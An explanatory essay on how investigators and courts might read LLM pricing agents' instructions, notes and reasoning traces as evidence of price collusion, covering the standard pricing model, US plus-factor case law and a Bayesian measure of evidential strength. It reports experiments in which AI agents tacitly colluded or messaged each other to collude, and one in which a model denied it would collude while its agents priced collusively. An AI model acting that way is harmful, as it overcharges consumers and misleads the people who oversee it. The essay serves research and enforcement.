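# Reading AI agents' instructions and reasoning as evidence of collusion

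## AI agents in markets and the text they leave behind

An AI pricing agent is a program that sets a firm's prices using a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The firm describes the job in ordinary language. In each round of trading, the agent returns a price and usually some paragraphs about how it weighed the decision and what to remember next time. Similar agents can bid in auctions. Firms have started to buy such tools. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, among recent adopters of generative AI pricing. It also quotes a warning to such firms from Daniel Glad, a senior antitrust official at the US Justice Department, that "'The model did it' is not compliance" (*Old Crime, New Code*, 2026).

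Suppose two firms sell competing brands of a household product that costs each of them 1 to make, and each lets its own AI agent set the price. For months both agents have charged about 1.70, although ordinary competition would bring the price down to about 1.47. An investigator obtains the files. Each firm told its agent to make long-run profit its top priority and did not mention the competitor. One agent's notes to itself include the line "Try to avoid drastic drops in our price to prevent a price war" (an agent in the experiments by Fish and colleagues wrote those words). The reasoning before each price contains similar statements. Neither agent has ever sent the other a message.

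The investigator wants to infer why the price stays at 1.70. Each agent may be keeping its price up because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut. Or the line about price wars may be generic business caution, and the agents may never have tried a lower price. There is also the legal question of whether the files contain any evidence of an agreement between the two firms.

### The repeated pricing game

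Most of the experiments use the same small market model. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used it to study an earlier generation of learning algorithms, and Fish and colleagues later used it to study language models. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) runs both types of program in this market model, and *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) calls it the field's standard benchmark.

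In each round, two firms set their prices simultaneously. Customers then choose, and each firm learns both prices and its own sales and profit. Each run in Fish and colleagues' experiments lasts 300 rounds. The agents do not know how demand works, can communicate only through prices, and do not know whether a person or a program sets the rival's price.

In the classic textbook version of price competition, the cheaper of two identical products takes every customer. Here demand shifts smoothly towards the cheaper product. Out of 100 potential customers, the number who buy from firm 1 is

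$$q_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

The 2 represents the quality of the product, the 0.25 represents how different the two brands seem to customers, and the 1 in the denominator represents the option of buying nothing. A firm that undercuts its rival by 0.10 sells about one and a half times as much as the rival. If both firms raise their prices from 1.47 to 1.92, the share of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6% to about 27%.

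The competitive price is the one at which neither firm gains by changing its own price alone in a single round (economists call it the Nash price). Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, derives it. A slightly higher price earns more on each sale but drives some customers away, and the two effects balance when

$$p = 1 + \frac{0.25}{1-s}$$

where $s$ is the firm's share of the potential customers. Both firms meet this condition at a price of about 1.473, with $s$ at about 0.47. Someone who owned both firms would do the sum differently, since a customer who moves from one brand to the other is no loss to that owner. The condition becomes $p = 1 + 0.25/(1-2s)$, and the answer is about 1.925. This is the monopoly price, the one that maximises the firms' joint profit; Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, give it as 1.92. The demand formula then yields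 these profits per round:

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.70 | 1.70 | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.925 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

Researchers usually report where a market lies between the two benchmarks as the profit gain, Δ. Calvano and colleagues define it as

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

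where $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per firm, $\pi^N$ the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ the profit at the monopoly price. A competitive market scores 0 and a perfect cartel 1; firms that price below the competitive level score less than 0. For the two agents at 1.70, Δ is (30.4 − 22.3) / (33.7 − 22.3), or about 0.71. They have captured 71% of the extra profit that a monopolist could have had, although their price has covered only half the distance from 1.47 to 1.92, because profit rises steeply at first and flattens out near the monopoly price. Garra calculates the index from prices instead, and on that version the same market scores 0.50, so figures from different experiments are not always comparable.

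### Tacit collusion, punishment and agreement

The last row of the profit table shows why high prices are fragile. When both firms charge 1.925, firm A can cut to 1.66 and earn a little over 7 more in that round, largely at firm B's expense. If B responds by dropping to the competitive price and A ends up there too, each earns 22.3, a little over 11 less than before the cut. A then loses more in a single round than it gained from the cut. B's response is a punishment, meaning a reaction to a rival's price cut that makes the cut unprofitable.

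In tacit collusion, firms keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement, because each expects its rivals to keep prices high if it does and to punish it if it cuts them. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion by this link between what a firm does now and what its rivals do later, which produces the high prices. The threat of punishment must also be credible, meaning that the rivals would find it worthwhile to carry out.

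A high price alone therefore does not show collusion. Harrington's counterexample is a price floor that firms lobby for and the government sets above the competitive level. Prices are then high although no firm is punishing another. Incompetence can also keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues discuss an older simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, in which learning algorithms restricted output, and so raised prices, even when they were short-sighted and had no memory of past rounds. Algorithms without memory cannot punish, yet these restricted output more than the others did, which suggests that they had failed to learn their best strategy. The two agents at 1.70 might have failed in the same way. Against a rival that stays at 1.70, an agent would earn 32.1 a round instead of 30.4 by charging 1.57, but it will not discover this if it never tries that price.

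To separate the two explanations, Calvano and colleagues forced one of their trained algorithms to cut its price for a single round and observed the other's response. When both had been charging 1.78, the second algorithm cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, and both then gradually returned to their original price. The forced cut lowered the first algorithm's long-run profit by 3–4% on average. Across all the runs, more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable, and most punishments by the other algorithm ended within five to seven rounds. This response is good evidence of tacit collusion, and a record of steady high prices would not show it.

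Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US cartel law, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read it as a ban on agreements between competitors to limit competition, and the Supreme Court has described an agreement as, among other things, a "meeting of minds". Tacit collusion also rests on a mutual understanding, as Harrington points out, but it is lawful in the United States because courts consider how the firms reached that understanding. They require evidence that tends to rule out independent action. Successful plaintiffs have almost always had evidence of an overt act of communication, though courts also weigh circumstantial signs known as plus factors. Harrington argues that firms do not violate Section 1 when they independently adopt learning programs that then come to collude without human involvement.

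So the investigator could prove that the two agents punish each other's price cuts and still have no case under Section 1. The agents' writing might help with either question, but a passage that helps with one may not help with the other. The note about price wars is evidence of whether the agent expects retaliation, but not of whether people at the two firms have been in contact.

### The kinds of text

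What a passage can prove depends a good deal on who wrote it, for which reader, and whether it feeds into later decisions.

| Text | Who writes it | For whom | Does the agent read it again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The firm or the agent's developer | The agent | Yes, every round |
| Plans and notes | The agent | Itself, in later rounds | Yes, usually in the next round |
| Reasoning trace | The agent | No outside reader; it is working-out | Within the same reply; usually not in later rounds |
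| Messages | An agent, or a person | Another agent, a supplier, a customer | Often, as part of the conversation so far |
| Explanations for others | The agent | A manager, a customer, an auditor | Usually not when it sets prices |

A language model keeps no memory between requests, so the software around it has to supply all the context each round. In the design by Fish and colleagues, this context contains the instructions, the unit cost, a warning against prices above a ceiling, the market's history over the last 100 rounds, and the agent's own plans and insights from the previous round. The firm's instructions describe the plans and insights as files "written by a previous copy of yourself". These notes are both a record of the agent's thinking and an input to its next price. Memory of this sort has since become standard in commercial agents.

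In some designs, the agent's written reasoning does not carry over from one round to the next. Lee and Park give their agent the role of "pricing manager" and tell it only the previous round's prices and its cumulative profit. It must reason step by step and then name a price between 0 and 4. In round 11, the agent sees the price it set in round 10 but not the reasoning that led to it. An investigator who finds a remark about price wars in such an agent's trace therefore cannot treat it as a plan the agent carried into later rounds.

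In practice, an agent's notes are hard to separate from its reasoning trace. Fish and colleagues have the agent explain its reasoning, then write its plans and insights, and only then set a price. They remark that everything before the price can count as its chain of thought (the usual name for a reasoning trace). The order matters because a model writes its reply piece by piece, with each piece depending on those before it, so only text that comes before the price can influence it.

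Models mostly give explanations to other people after acting or in a separate conversation. In October 2024, for example, Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running GPT-4, whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers. It answered that it would not, and that fixing prices with competitors is illegal in many places. Yet in their main experiment, agents running GPT-4 kept prices above the competitive level. Even if a merchant asks the question sincerely, the answer is poor evidence of what the same model does when it sets a price.

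Agents in the basic game can't message each other because researchers want to know what happens without communication. Real agents often have email or chat. Fish and colleagues mention a test by the company Andon Labs in which models had ways to communicate and used them to collude.

### Tables of numbers, company emails and agents' words

The programs that Calvano and colleagues studied used Q-learning and left no prose. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two firms' prices from the last round, which could be any of 225 pairs. Everything it learned was stored in a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers, each an estimate of the long-run profit from charging a given price after a given pair. The program filled the table by trial and error, typically over several hundred thousand rounds or more.

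Anyone who has such a table can look up what the program would do in every possible situation, including after a price cut that never happened, but the table contains no reasons. A language model agent gives reasons in plain English from the first round. However, nobody can list what it would do in all circumstances, and because it chooses partly at random, the same files can produce a different price on a second run.

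An agent's text resembles company emails, the traditional evidence in a cartel case, more than it resembles the tables, but the similarity is partly misleading. A manager who writes an email has a memory and intentions that exist apart from it, may know that lawyers will read it one day, and can explain it under oath. An agent cannot testify in this way, and if someone later asks it what an old note meant, its answer is another explanation written for other people.

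An investigator can get evidence from an AI agent that no court can get from a manager. If the firm has kept full logs, there is text for every decision. The 42 main runs by Fish and colleagues produced 88,419 sentences of plans. With the same model and the saved files, the investigator can also rerun a particular decision after deleting, for example, a sentence about price wars, and see what the agent charges. Fish and colleagues ran experiments of this kind because they said it was not clear that their agents interpreted such sentences as a human reader would.

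## How courts infer an agreement from plus factors

The investigator with the two agents' files has no recording of the firms' managers agreeing to charge 1.70, and most cartel cases start without one. In the United States, price fixing can bring up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times what they overpaid, so people who fix prices take care to leave little evidence.

*The Probative Synergy of Plus Factors in Price-Fixing Litigation* (Leslie, 2021) describes the two-step method American courts use when direct proof is missing. The plaintiff first shows that the firms acted in parallel, usually by raising prices at about the same time. Courts call this conscious parallelism. It does not prove an agreement, because each firm may simply be watching the others. The plaintiff then presents plus factors to show that an agreement, rather than separate decisions, produced the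 parallel conduct. No court has drawn up a complete list of plus factors or set a minimum number.

Parallel conduct would be easy to show for the two agents. The dispute would be about plus factors.

### From Interstate Circuit to Twombly

In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose restrictions on cinemas that showed films after their first run, including a ban on showing the best films in double features. The distributors went along, a radical departure from the industry's earlier practice. The Supreme Court did not require proof that the distributors had agreed among themselves. It was enough that each joined in knowing that others had been invited to act together. The Court also held it against the distributors that they did not call the managers who could have explained the decision as witnesses.

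In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), a cinema owner sued distributors that had all refused to supply it with first-run films, and lost. The Supreme Court said that conscious parallelism had not yet "read conspiracy out of the Sherman Act entirely". After that, a plaintiff had to show more than that firms knew they depended on one another and copied one another's moves.

*Matsushita* (1986) raised the standard plaintiffs must meet to reach trial. American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring to sell below cost, drive them out of business and then charge monopoly prices. The Court held that conduct as consistent with lawful competition as with conspiracy does not by itself support an inference of conspiracy. The plaintiff must offer evidence that tends to exclude independent action, and the judge may ask whether the alleged plot makes economic sense. The Court worried that mistaken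 findings of conspiracy would deter firms from cutting prices. Kovacic, Marshall and colleagues (2011), in *Plus Factors and Agreement in Antitrust Law*, point out that this worry has much less force when the alleged conspiracy is to raise prices.

*Twombly* (2007) extended a similar test to the start of a lawsuit. The plaintiffs alleged that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. The Court said that a complaint must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and that parallel conduct plus a bare assertion of conspiracy was not enough. One reason was the cost of discovery, when each side must hand over its internal documents.

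Agents' instructions and notes are stored on the firms' own computers, so a private plaintiff would normally have to show that an agreement is plausible from prices and public facts before seeing them. A public authority that can demand documents during an investigation could see them earlier.

### The main plus factors

**Motive.** Almost any firm would earn more if its rivals charged more, so evidence of motive is most useful when it shows why these particular firms would want to stop competing. Leslie gives the example of firms that already fix prices abroad. If American prices stay low, traders can buy in the United States and undercut the cartel elsewhere, so its members have a reason to fix American prices too.

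One plus factor is an **act against a firm's own interest**, meaning one that would cost the firm money unless its rivals did the same. In litigation over text messaging, customers alleged that four phone companies with 90% of the market had raised prices while their costs fell steeply. Judge Richard Posner explained in 2010 that this was odd because falling costs give a firm acting alone a reason to cut its price slightly and take customers from the others.

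One plus factor is the exchange of private information. Archer Daniels Midland gave its rivals in the market for lysine, an animal feed additive, details of its technology, manufacturing costs and capacity to build trust within their cartel. Kovacic and colleagues suggest asking what the sender stood to gain. Any firm would like to see a competitor's sales records, but the competitor has no reason to supply them if it is acting alone.

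**Communications.** Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, once telephoned the president of Braniff Airlines, told him to raise his fares by 20% and promised to follow the next morning. The Braniff president recorded the call and gave it to the government, so there was an invitation to collude but no agreement. When parallel price rises follow such an invitation, courts treat the combination as one of the strongest circumstantial signs of a conspiracy.

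**Enforcement.** Cartel members need to catch and deter cheating. Makers of high-fructose corn syrup bought it from each other even when the buyer could have produced it more cheaply itself. Purchases like these let a firm that has sold more than its quota compensate one that has sold less. Retaliatory price cuts can also enforce an agreement, but they are weaker evidence of one because, as Kovacic and colleagues note, prices can fall for many innocent reasons.

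**Pretextual explanations.** A false explanation counts against a firm because a firm with nothing to hide can usually give the true one. One supplier, for example, said it refused to sell to a company because the company was a credit risk, although the company had offered to pay cash. Courts draw a similar inference from attempts to hide contact. In a case about urethane chemicals, the evidence included calls to competitors from pay phones and with a prepaid phone card.

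Reading documents is essential for some of these factors and helpful for others. Someone has to read a firm's files to find a rival's price list, a message that arranged a meeting, or an internal memo that contradicts the firm's public explanation. Economists can use prices and costs to show that a firm acted against its own interest, but a memo showing that managers knew a price cut would be profitable is far more convincing. Purchases between rivals appear in the accounts, but the reason for them is more likely to be in the correspondence. Courts also consider market structure, which can be established with hardly any internal documents.

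Even an apparently damning document needs interpretation. In the text messaging case, an employee of one of the phone companies described the industry's price increases as collusive in an email, but the court still ruled for the companies in 2015. Economists use "tacit collusion" to describe lawful follow-the-leader pricing, so the word alone could not prove an agreement. A company could make the same argument about an AI agent's note that recommends "coordination" with a competitor.

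### What a cartel has to do

Kovacic and colleagues (Kovacic was then a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies) complain that courts keep plus factors in one undifferentiated heap. They examine a list of fourteen compiled by Posner. Nine concern pricing, only one concerns communication, and none concerns changes in incentives inside a firm. Their own classification starts from what a working cartel does:

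- It raises prices above the level they would otherwise have reached.
- It reduces the industry's total output.
- It changes incentives within each firm so that employees compete less.
- It divides the gains, for example by market share, customer or territory.
- It moves money or goods between members to correct departures from that division.
- It communicates and monitors compliance.
- It stands ready to abandon the arrangement if members keep cheating.
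- Once rivalry has gone, it may behave like a single dominant firm, for instance by squeezing out competitors that have not joined.

A plus factor should be evidence of at least one of these activities. Its strength as evidence depends on how many times more likely it is with collusion than without. The article uses the term "super plus factor" for conduct that can occur in a cartel but is highly unlikely otherwise.

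The authors' most detailed example concerns sales staff. In September 1989, divisional heads of the vitamin makers Roche, BASF and Rhône-Poulenc met in Zurich and agreed on a policy of "price before volume". Many firms reward sales staff for winning market share, which staff do partly by cutting prices. This is a problem for a cartel, whose members have promised each other not to cut prices. A member therefore starts to reward staff for keeping the price up and stops rewarding them for extra sales.

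Suppose a firm adopted this policy alone. Its product is almost identical to its rivals', so buyers who resisted its prices would move to competitors whose staff were still chasing sales, and the firm would quickly lose business. A firm has little reason to adopt the policy unless it expects the others to do the same, so finding it across an industry is strong evidence of an explicit agreement.

Cartels often produce stable market shares, but technology can too. The machines that make linerboard, the flat outer layer of cardboard boxes, run at a single speed day and night and stop for only about ten days a year, so each producer's share of output hardly changes even if nobody colludes.

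The argument about sales staff works only for products that are nearly interchangeable. In the standard pricing game the two brands differ, so giving up some volume for a higher margin can make sense for a firm acting alone. An instruction telling an agent to protect its price and ignore volume is therefore not a super plus factor in that game.

### Weighing the factors together

The Supreme Court told judges in *Continental Ore* (1962) to look at a conspiracy as a whole rather than discard each piece of evidence after examining it. Leslie argues that lower courts repeat this rule and then break it. A judge says, correctly, that neither a concentrated market "without more" nor the "mere" opportunity to conspire proves collusion. The judge then mistakenly treats evidence that is insufficient on its own as no evidence at all, and dismisses every factor in turn until none is left.

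Leslie instead argues that one factor can make another stronger evidence of an agreement, which he calls probative synergy. Rivals might have an innocent reason to report completed sales to each other, or to buy each other's products. They are much less likely to do both innocently, because together the reports and purchases form a complete system for detecting and correcting cheating.

The argument is persuasive up to a point, but extra factors do not always add much. Kovacic and colleagues acknowledge that a combination may be stronger or weaker than a single factor. Two facts with the same innocent cause are little stronger as evidence than one. This matters a great deal with agents, because they can write the same cautious remark about price wars in every round, and three hundred copies of it do not count as three hundred separate plus factors.

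Leslie (2023) argues in *The Factor/Element Distinction in Antitrust Litigation* that some judges also err by treating the absence of one plus factor, such as communication between competitors or a system for punishing cheats, as evidence that there was no conspiracy. A plaintiff must prove every element of a claim to win, but doesn't have to prove any individual plus factor. Leslie objects that cartels can operate without leaving evidence of any particular factor, and that they can learn from such rulings what to avoid.

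This seems right about the legal burden but a little too strong about inference. If nearly all cartels leave a certain trace and other firms rarely do, a thorough search that fails to find it should lower one's suspicion somewhat. If few cartels leave the trace, failing to find it should barely change one's suspicion.

### The argument about concentrated markets

Most markets in the agent experiments have two sellers. Leslie (2025), in *Antitrust's Interdependence Paradox*, argues that American courts have made conspiracies hardest to prove in markets with few sellers, where they are most likely. A small group can more easily negotiate a price, keep it secret and notice cheating, and each member gets a larger share of the profits. Courts therefore used to count concentration as a plus factor. Many now reason that firms in a concentrated market have no need to conspire, because they can reach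 high prices by watching one another.

Courts apply that reasoning to other evidence too. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, gives less weight to motive and to acts against self-interest when the defendants are oligopolists (a few firms that dominate a market), because in its view both "largely restate the phenomenon of interdependence". Judges have discounted high barriers to entry, uniform products and public signals about future prices in the same way.

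Courts have serious reasons for their caution. Kovacic and colleagues imagine two firms that make an identical product for $10 a unit and publicly announce their prices in each period. Their joint profit is highest at $25, and after some trial and error both charge that price. Firm B then tries $24.50 and takes every customer. Firm A responds by charging $10 for many periods before returning to $25, and eventually both settle there. The firms' only contact has been through their announced prices, and each has done what a sensible business would do once it understood that its profit depended on the other's reaction.

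It is hard to see what a court could order these firms to do differently. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, said that interdependent pricing is not desirable, but that no judge can realistically tell a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors will respond. Kovacic and colleagues think courts would probably call the $25 price an agreement if they did not have to worry about the remedy.

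Leslie replies that real firms in concentrated markets do conspire, because talking lets them renegotiate prices, set up enforcement and avoid misunderstandings. The vitamins cartel supports this. Only Roche and BASF made one form of vitamin A throughout the 1990s, and according to Kovacic and colleagues even they needed explicit communication and transfers to reach monopoly prices. Part of the reason is that industrial buyers invite competing bids, play sellers off against each other and look for new suppliers, which makes a silent understanding hard to sustain.

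The two sides are partly answering different questions. Concentration makes a conspiracy more likely, as Leslie says, but it also makes parallel pricing without a conspiracy more likely. Once the parallel prices are known, concentration helps only to the extent that it favours one explanation over the other, and it may not favour either very strongly. The weakness of that evidence is no reason to dismiss a secret exchange of price lists, which is not explained by firms merely observing each other's prices.

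The courts' position is stronger when AI agents set the prices. Leslie's best evidence is that human managers have needed to talk to keep prices high, but the agents tested by Fish and colleagues kept them high without talking. Shoppers buying a household product also take the posted price, whereas a vitamin maker's customers bargain. A defendant with such an agent could plausibly say that it had no need for an agreement.

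### Counterparts in an agent's text

For each of the main plus factors, the table lists a possible counterpart in what agents read and write, and a reason why that counterpart may be weaker evidence than it seems.

| Plus factor | Possible counterpart in text | Why it may prove less |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Notes saying that both firms gain if prices stay high | Any competent analysis of the market would find this |
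| Act against own interest | Reasoning that finds a price cut profitable this round, then rejects it | The agent may be mistaken, or may lawfully fear retaliation |
| Exchange of private information | A rival's costs or unannounced prices among the agent's inputs | The data may come from a customer or a public source |
| Communications | A message that proposes or accepts a price | People at the firm may not know of it |
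| Enforcement | A plan to match any cut until the rival raises its price again | Tacit collusion needs the same plan |
| Pretext | An explanation to a manager that contradicts the reasoning trace | Models can explain themselves wrongly with nothing to hide |
| "Price before volume" | An instruction to hold the price and disregard lost sales | It may suit a firm with a distinctive product |

A more serious weakness of the analogy is that courts use plus factors to infer what people at competing firms understood and intended, which an agent's text may not show. When an executive writes that a competitor supports a price increase, a court learns something about the executive's knowledge, and the executive acts for the firm. An agent may write a similar sentence in a file that no employee ever opens. That sentence could be good evidence of how the agent will set its next price without being evidence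 of what anyone at the firm knew or intended.

Pricing agents can also coordinate without anyone intending it. In *Interstate Circuit*, the distributors knew they had been invited to join a common plan. But two firms might each buy a pricing agent, ask it to maximise profit and never learn that the agents had settled into punishing each other's price cuts. Harrington would find no violation of Section 1 in that case.

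Several plus factors also rely on assumptions about rational people that may not hold for a language model. An act against a firm's own interest is suspicious because firms seldom give up profit for no reason, but an agent may do so by mistake. A manager's lie suggests that the manager knows there is something to hide, but a model can produce a false account of its own decision without any such knowledge.

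Similar wording can also mislead. If managers at two firms describe their strategy in the same unusual phrase, they may well have talked, but two agents running on the same model may share a phrase because the model learned it in training.

An agent's instructions and notes are most like company documents when a person wrote or read them. A manager who tells an agent not to undercut a named competitor has put an intention in writing, much as in an email to the sales department. An agent's notes can also be evidence about a manager who reads them, sees that the agent is keeping prices up by threatening retaliation, and leaves it running. Even then, the notes would show only what one firm knew and accepted, and the plaintiff would still need evidence that the competitor was party to an agreement.

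## Measuring how strongly a passage of text points to collusion

A note about price wars is evidence of collusion only to the extent that colluding agents write such notes more often than other agents do. Kovacic and colleagues express this as a ratio, which they call the strength of a plus factor:

$$S = \frac{P[F \mid C]}{P[F \mid \text{not } C]}$$

Here F is the piece of evidence, C is collusion, and the vertical bar means "given". If 30% of colluding agents write about price wars and 10% of other agents do, the strength S is 3. Evidence with a strength of 1 is worthless, because it is equally common whether or not agents collude. Evidence with a strength below 1 counts against collusion, and Kovacic and colleagues call it a "minus" factor.

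### From strength to probability

How likely collusion is after the investigator finds the evidence also depends on how likely it was before. By Bayes' theorem,

$$P[C \mid F] = \frac{P[F \mid C]\,P[C]}{P[F \mid C]\,P[C] + P[F \mid \text{not } C]\,P[\text{not } C]}$$

Now divide the top and bottom of the fraction by $P[F \mid C]\,P[C]$. The top becomes 1. The bottom becomes 1 plus $P[\text{not } C]/P[C]$ divided by S. With O for $P[\text{not } C]/P[C]$, the odds against collusion before the evidence, the result is

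$$P[C \mid F] = \frac{1}{1 + O/S}$$

In other words, the evidence divides the odds against collusion by S.

Kovacic and colleagues give two examples with invented figures. Both start from a probability of 0.25 that a cartel was operating, so O is 3. In the first, 15% of cartels switch their sales staff to "price before volume" and only 0.1% of other industries do, so S is 150 and the probability of a cartel rises to 0.98. In the second, market shares are stable in two thirds of cartels and a fifth of competitive markets, so S is 3.33 and the probability rises to 0.53. Stable shares are more than four times as common among cartels as the sales policy, but they are much weaker evidence because they are also common in competitive markets.

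C has to mean the same thing throughout a calculation. Kovacic and colleagues use it for explicit collusion, in which competitors communicate or pay each other. For an agent's text, C could also mean tacit collusion, and the same passage can be stronger evidence of one than of the other. For example, a plan to match every price cut may be good evidence of tacit collusion but very weak evidence of explicit collusion.

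The starting probability already reflects the parallel prices, so an investigator who begins from the fact that both agents charge 1.70 cannot count that price again as a plus factor. The investigator should also estimate P[F given not C] from markets where prices are equally high for an innocent reason, not from markets where agents charge 1.47.

### Evidence that overlaps

Suppose the investigator finds a second piece of evidence. The first has already divided the odds by its strength, $S_1$. The second divides them again by its conditional strength:

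$$S_{2|1} = \frac{P[F_2 \mid C, F_1]}{P[F_2 \mid \text{not } C, F_1]}$$

This is how many times more likely the second piece is with collusion than without it, among cases where the first is present. The two together have a strength of $S_1 \times S_{2|1}$. If the two pieces are independent, the conditional strength equals the second piece's own strength. It can also be higher than that, which Leslie calls probative synergy. If the second piece nearly always accompanies the first, with or without collusion, its conditional strength is close to 1 and it adds almost no evidence.

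Kovacic and colleagues take a 90% probability as a rough threshold for a criminal conviction. Starting from even odds, one factor with a strength of 10 is enough to reach it, as are two independent factors with a strength of 4 each, or four with a strength of 2 each. Five independent factors with a strength of 1.6 each would also be enough, so whether a passage reaches the threshold can depend on whether five similar sentences count as five factors.

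### The sentences about price wars

Fish and colleagues report enough numbers to try the method on text. They ran 21 markets in which the agents' instructions repeated the importance of long-run profit, and 21 in which the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Agents in the first group charged more. An automated comparison of meanings identified 221 of the 88,419 sentences in both groups' plans as being about avoiding price wars. The higher-pricing group wrote 60.4% of those 221 sentences but 49.0% of all sentences.

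| | Higher-pricing group | Lower-pricing group |
|---|---|---|
| All sentences in plans | about 43,300 | about 45,100 |
| Sentences about avoiding price wars | about 133 | about 88 |
| Rate per thousand | 3.1 | 1.9 |

If the first group stands for collusion and the second for its absence, S is about 1.6. A starting probability of 0.25 then rises to 1/(1 + 3/1.6), or about 0.35.

Fish and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it only illustrates the method, because both groups priced above the competitive level. The lower-pricing group, treated here as innocent, charged 1.69 on average and earned 28.6 per firm in each round, a profit gain of about 0.55. If some of that group's markets were colluding, the calculation understates the strength of the sentences as evidence of collusion. For example, if half of them were colluding, along with every market in the other group, a true strength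 of 4 would show up as 1.6.

Another problem is that the figure applies to a sentence picked at random, whereas an investigator searches the whole file for the words "price war". Over 300 rounds, each agent in the higher-pricing group wrote an average of about 3.2 of these sentences, and each agent in the other group about 2.1. If chance alone decided which agents wrote them, about 96% of agents in the first group and 88% in the second would have written at least one. Finding one in the file would then have a strength of only 1.1.

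### Many sentences from one run

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that mentioned avoiding price wars 97 times in fewer than 345 rounds. Multiplying 1.6 by itself 97 times gives a strength of more than 10 billion billion, which would make collusion almost certain from nearly any starting odds.

Multiplying the strengths is wrong because the mentions are not independent. The same model writes all of them, from a market history that changes little between rounds, and it rereads its earlier plans each time. Once an agent has written about price wars, it will probably do so again whether or not it is colluding. Given the earlier mentions, the second mention therefore has a strength close to 1, and the ninety-seventh has a strength even closer to 1.

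Prices show the same dependence. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets with four sellers for 200 rounds and measured the profit gain in three successive blocks of 50 rounds. Differences between runs accounted for 75% to 99% of the variation, depending on which models were selling. Lee therefore treats each run as one observation. By that standard, Fish and colleagues have 42 observations, not 88,419. The two agents in each of their markets don't count separately either, since each responds to the other's prices.

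### Running the agents again

In a case about human managers, the two probabilities in S are mostly guesses. Kovacic and colleagues explain that the records of convicted cartels cannot supply them because those records contain no innocent firms, the cartels that authorities catch may differ from those that escape, and the strength of a factor varies between industries. It is also impossible to observe how the 1990s vitamin market would have behaved without the cartel.

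With AI agents, an experimenter can come close to this by running the same model many times in a setting that produces collusion and many times in one that produces competition, then counting how often the passage appears in each. The experimenter has to decide which runs are collusive without using the agents' words, because otherwise the argument is circular. One way is to force one agent to cut its price and see whether its rival punishes the cut, as Calvano and colleagues did.

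Competitive runs are fairly easy to produce. Keppo and colleagues told their agents how much to value future profits. Pairs that valued them highly charged 1.80 on average, and pairs that cared only about the current round charged 1.47, the competitive price. Garra brought prices close to the competitive level by subtracting expected legal damages from the agents' payoffs.

The choice of comparison can decide the result, however. An agent told to ignore the future has little reason to write about price wars, so comparing it with a patient agent partly measures the effect of the instructions. Fish and colleagues found a version of this problem when they added to the lower-pricing instructions that earlier profits are preferable to later ones. The average price hardly changed (1.685 instead of 1.689), but the agents' plans were 1.8 times as likely as before to express concern about price wars.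 They were also 1.2 times as likely to do so as the higher-pricing group's plans, although that difference was not statistically significant. With these runs as the comparison, a plan that expresses this concern would have a strength of about 0.8 and would count slightly against collusion.

A better comparison would keep the instructions the same and replace the rival, for instance with a program that charges 1.70 whatever the agent does. Prices could then stay high even though collusion would be impossible.

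The number of runs limits what an experimenter can show. Keppo and colleagues did only ten per condition, because a full run of 1,000 rounds took two to three days. Suppose a passage appeared in all ten collusive runs and in none of ten competitive ones. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true frequency in competitive runs could be as high as 26%, so its strength might be only about 4. To show that it appears in fewer than one in a thousand competitive runs, an experimenter would need about 3,000 such runs in which it never appeared. Small experiments can therefore establish moderate strength at most, which is too little for a super plus factor.

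Models differ in what they write as well as in how they price. Lee gave four models the same instructions. Agents running DeepSeek's model used the phrase "price war" in 52.8% of rounds, and those running Claude used it in 3.9%. Markets with only Claude agents had an average profit gain of 0.79, compared with 0.24 for markets with only DeepSeek agents. Someone who pooled the two models would therefore conclude that the phrase is strong evidence of competition. The DeepSeek agents also described their prices as tacit collusion whether they were near the competitive level or well above it, so that description is probably very weak evidence of collusion for that model.

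The absence of cooperative language is equally hard to compare across models. Lee and Park found no such language in the reasoning traces of any of their six open-source models, including Mistral 7B, which priced slightly above the competitive level, so its absence from a Mistral agent's trace does not indicate that the agent isn't colluding.

The strength of a passage as evidence may be different for the next version of a model than for the one it was measured on. When Fish and colleagues gave the higher-pricing instructions to GPT-5.2 in February 2026, it charged 1.79 on average and had a profit gain of about 0.43, whereas GPT-4 had come close to monopoly profits. Garra also found less monopoly-like prices with DeepSeek-V3.1. Providers can change a model without notice. Lee collected the data on two consecutive days and could not rule out that a model had changed between them. In markets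 that mixed Gemini and GPT agents, the average profit gain was 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second, but there were eleven types of market to compare, so one such difference could be due to chance.

**One gap between laboratory and market** is the software around the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical products, where the cheaper one takes every customer. Agents that saw the rival's past prices and set a new price every round could keep prices high. Other agents saw a summary of past results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, chose the probabilities of charging various prices. When these agents faced each other, their prices moved towards the competitive level. A rerun with the original model and instructions but different software could therefore produce competitive prices where the original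 agents kept prices high, or the reverse.

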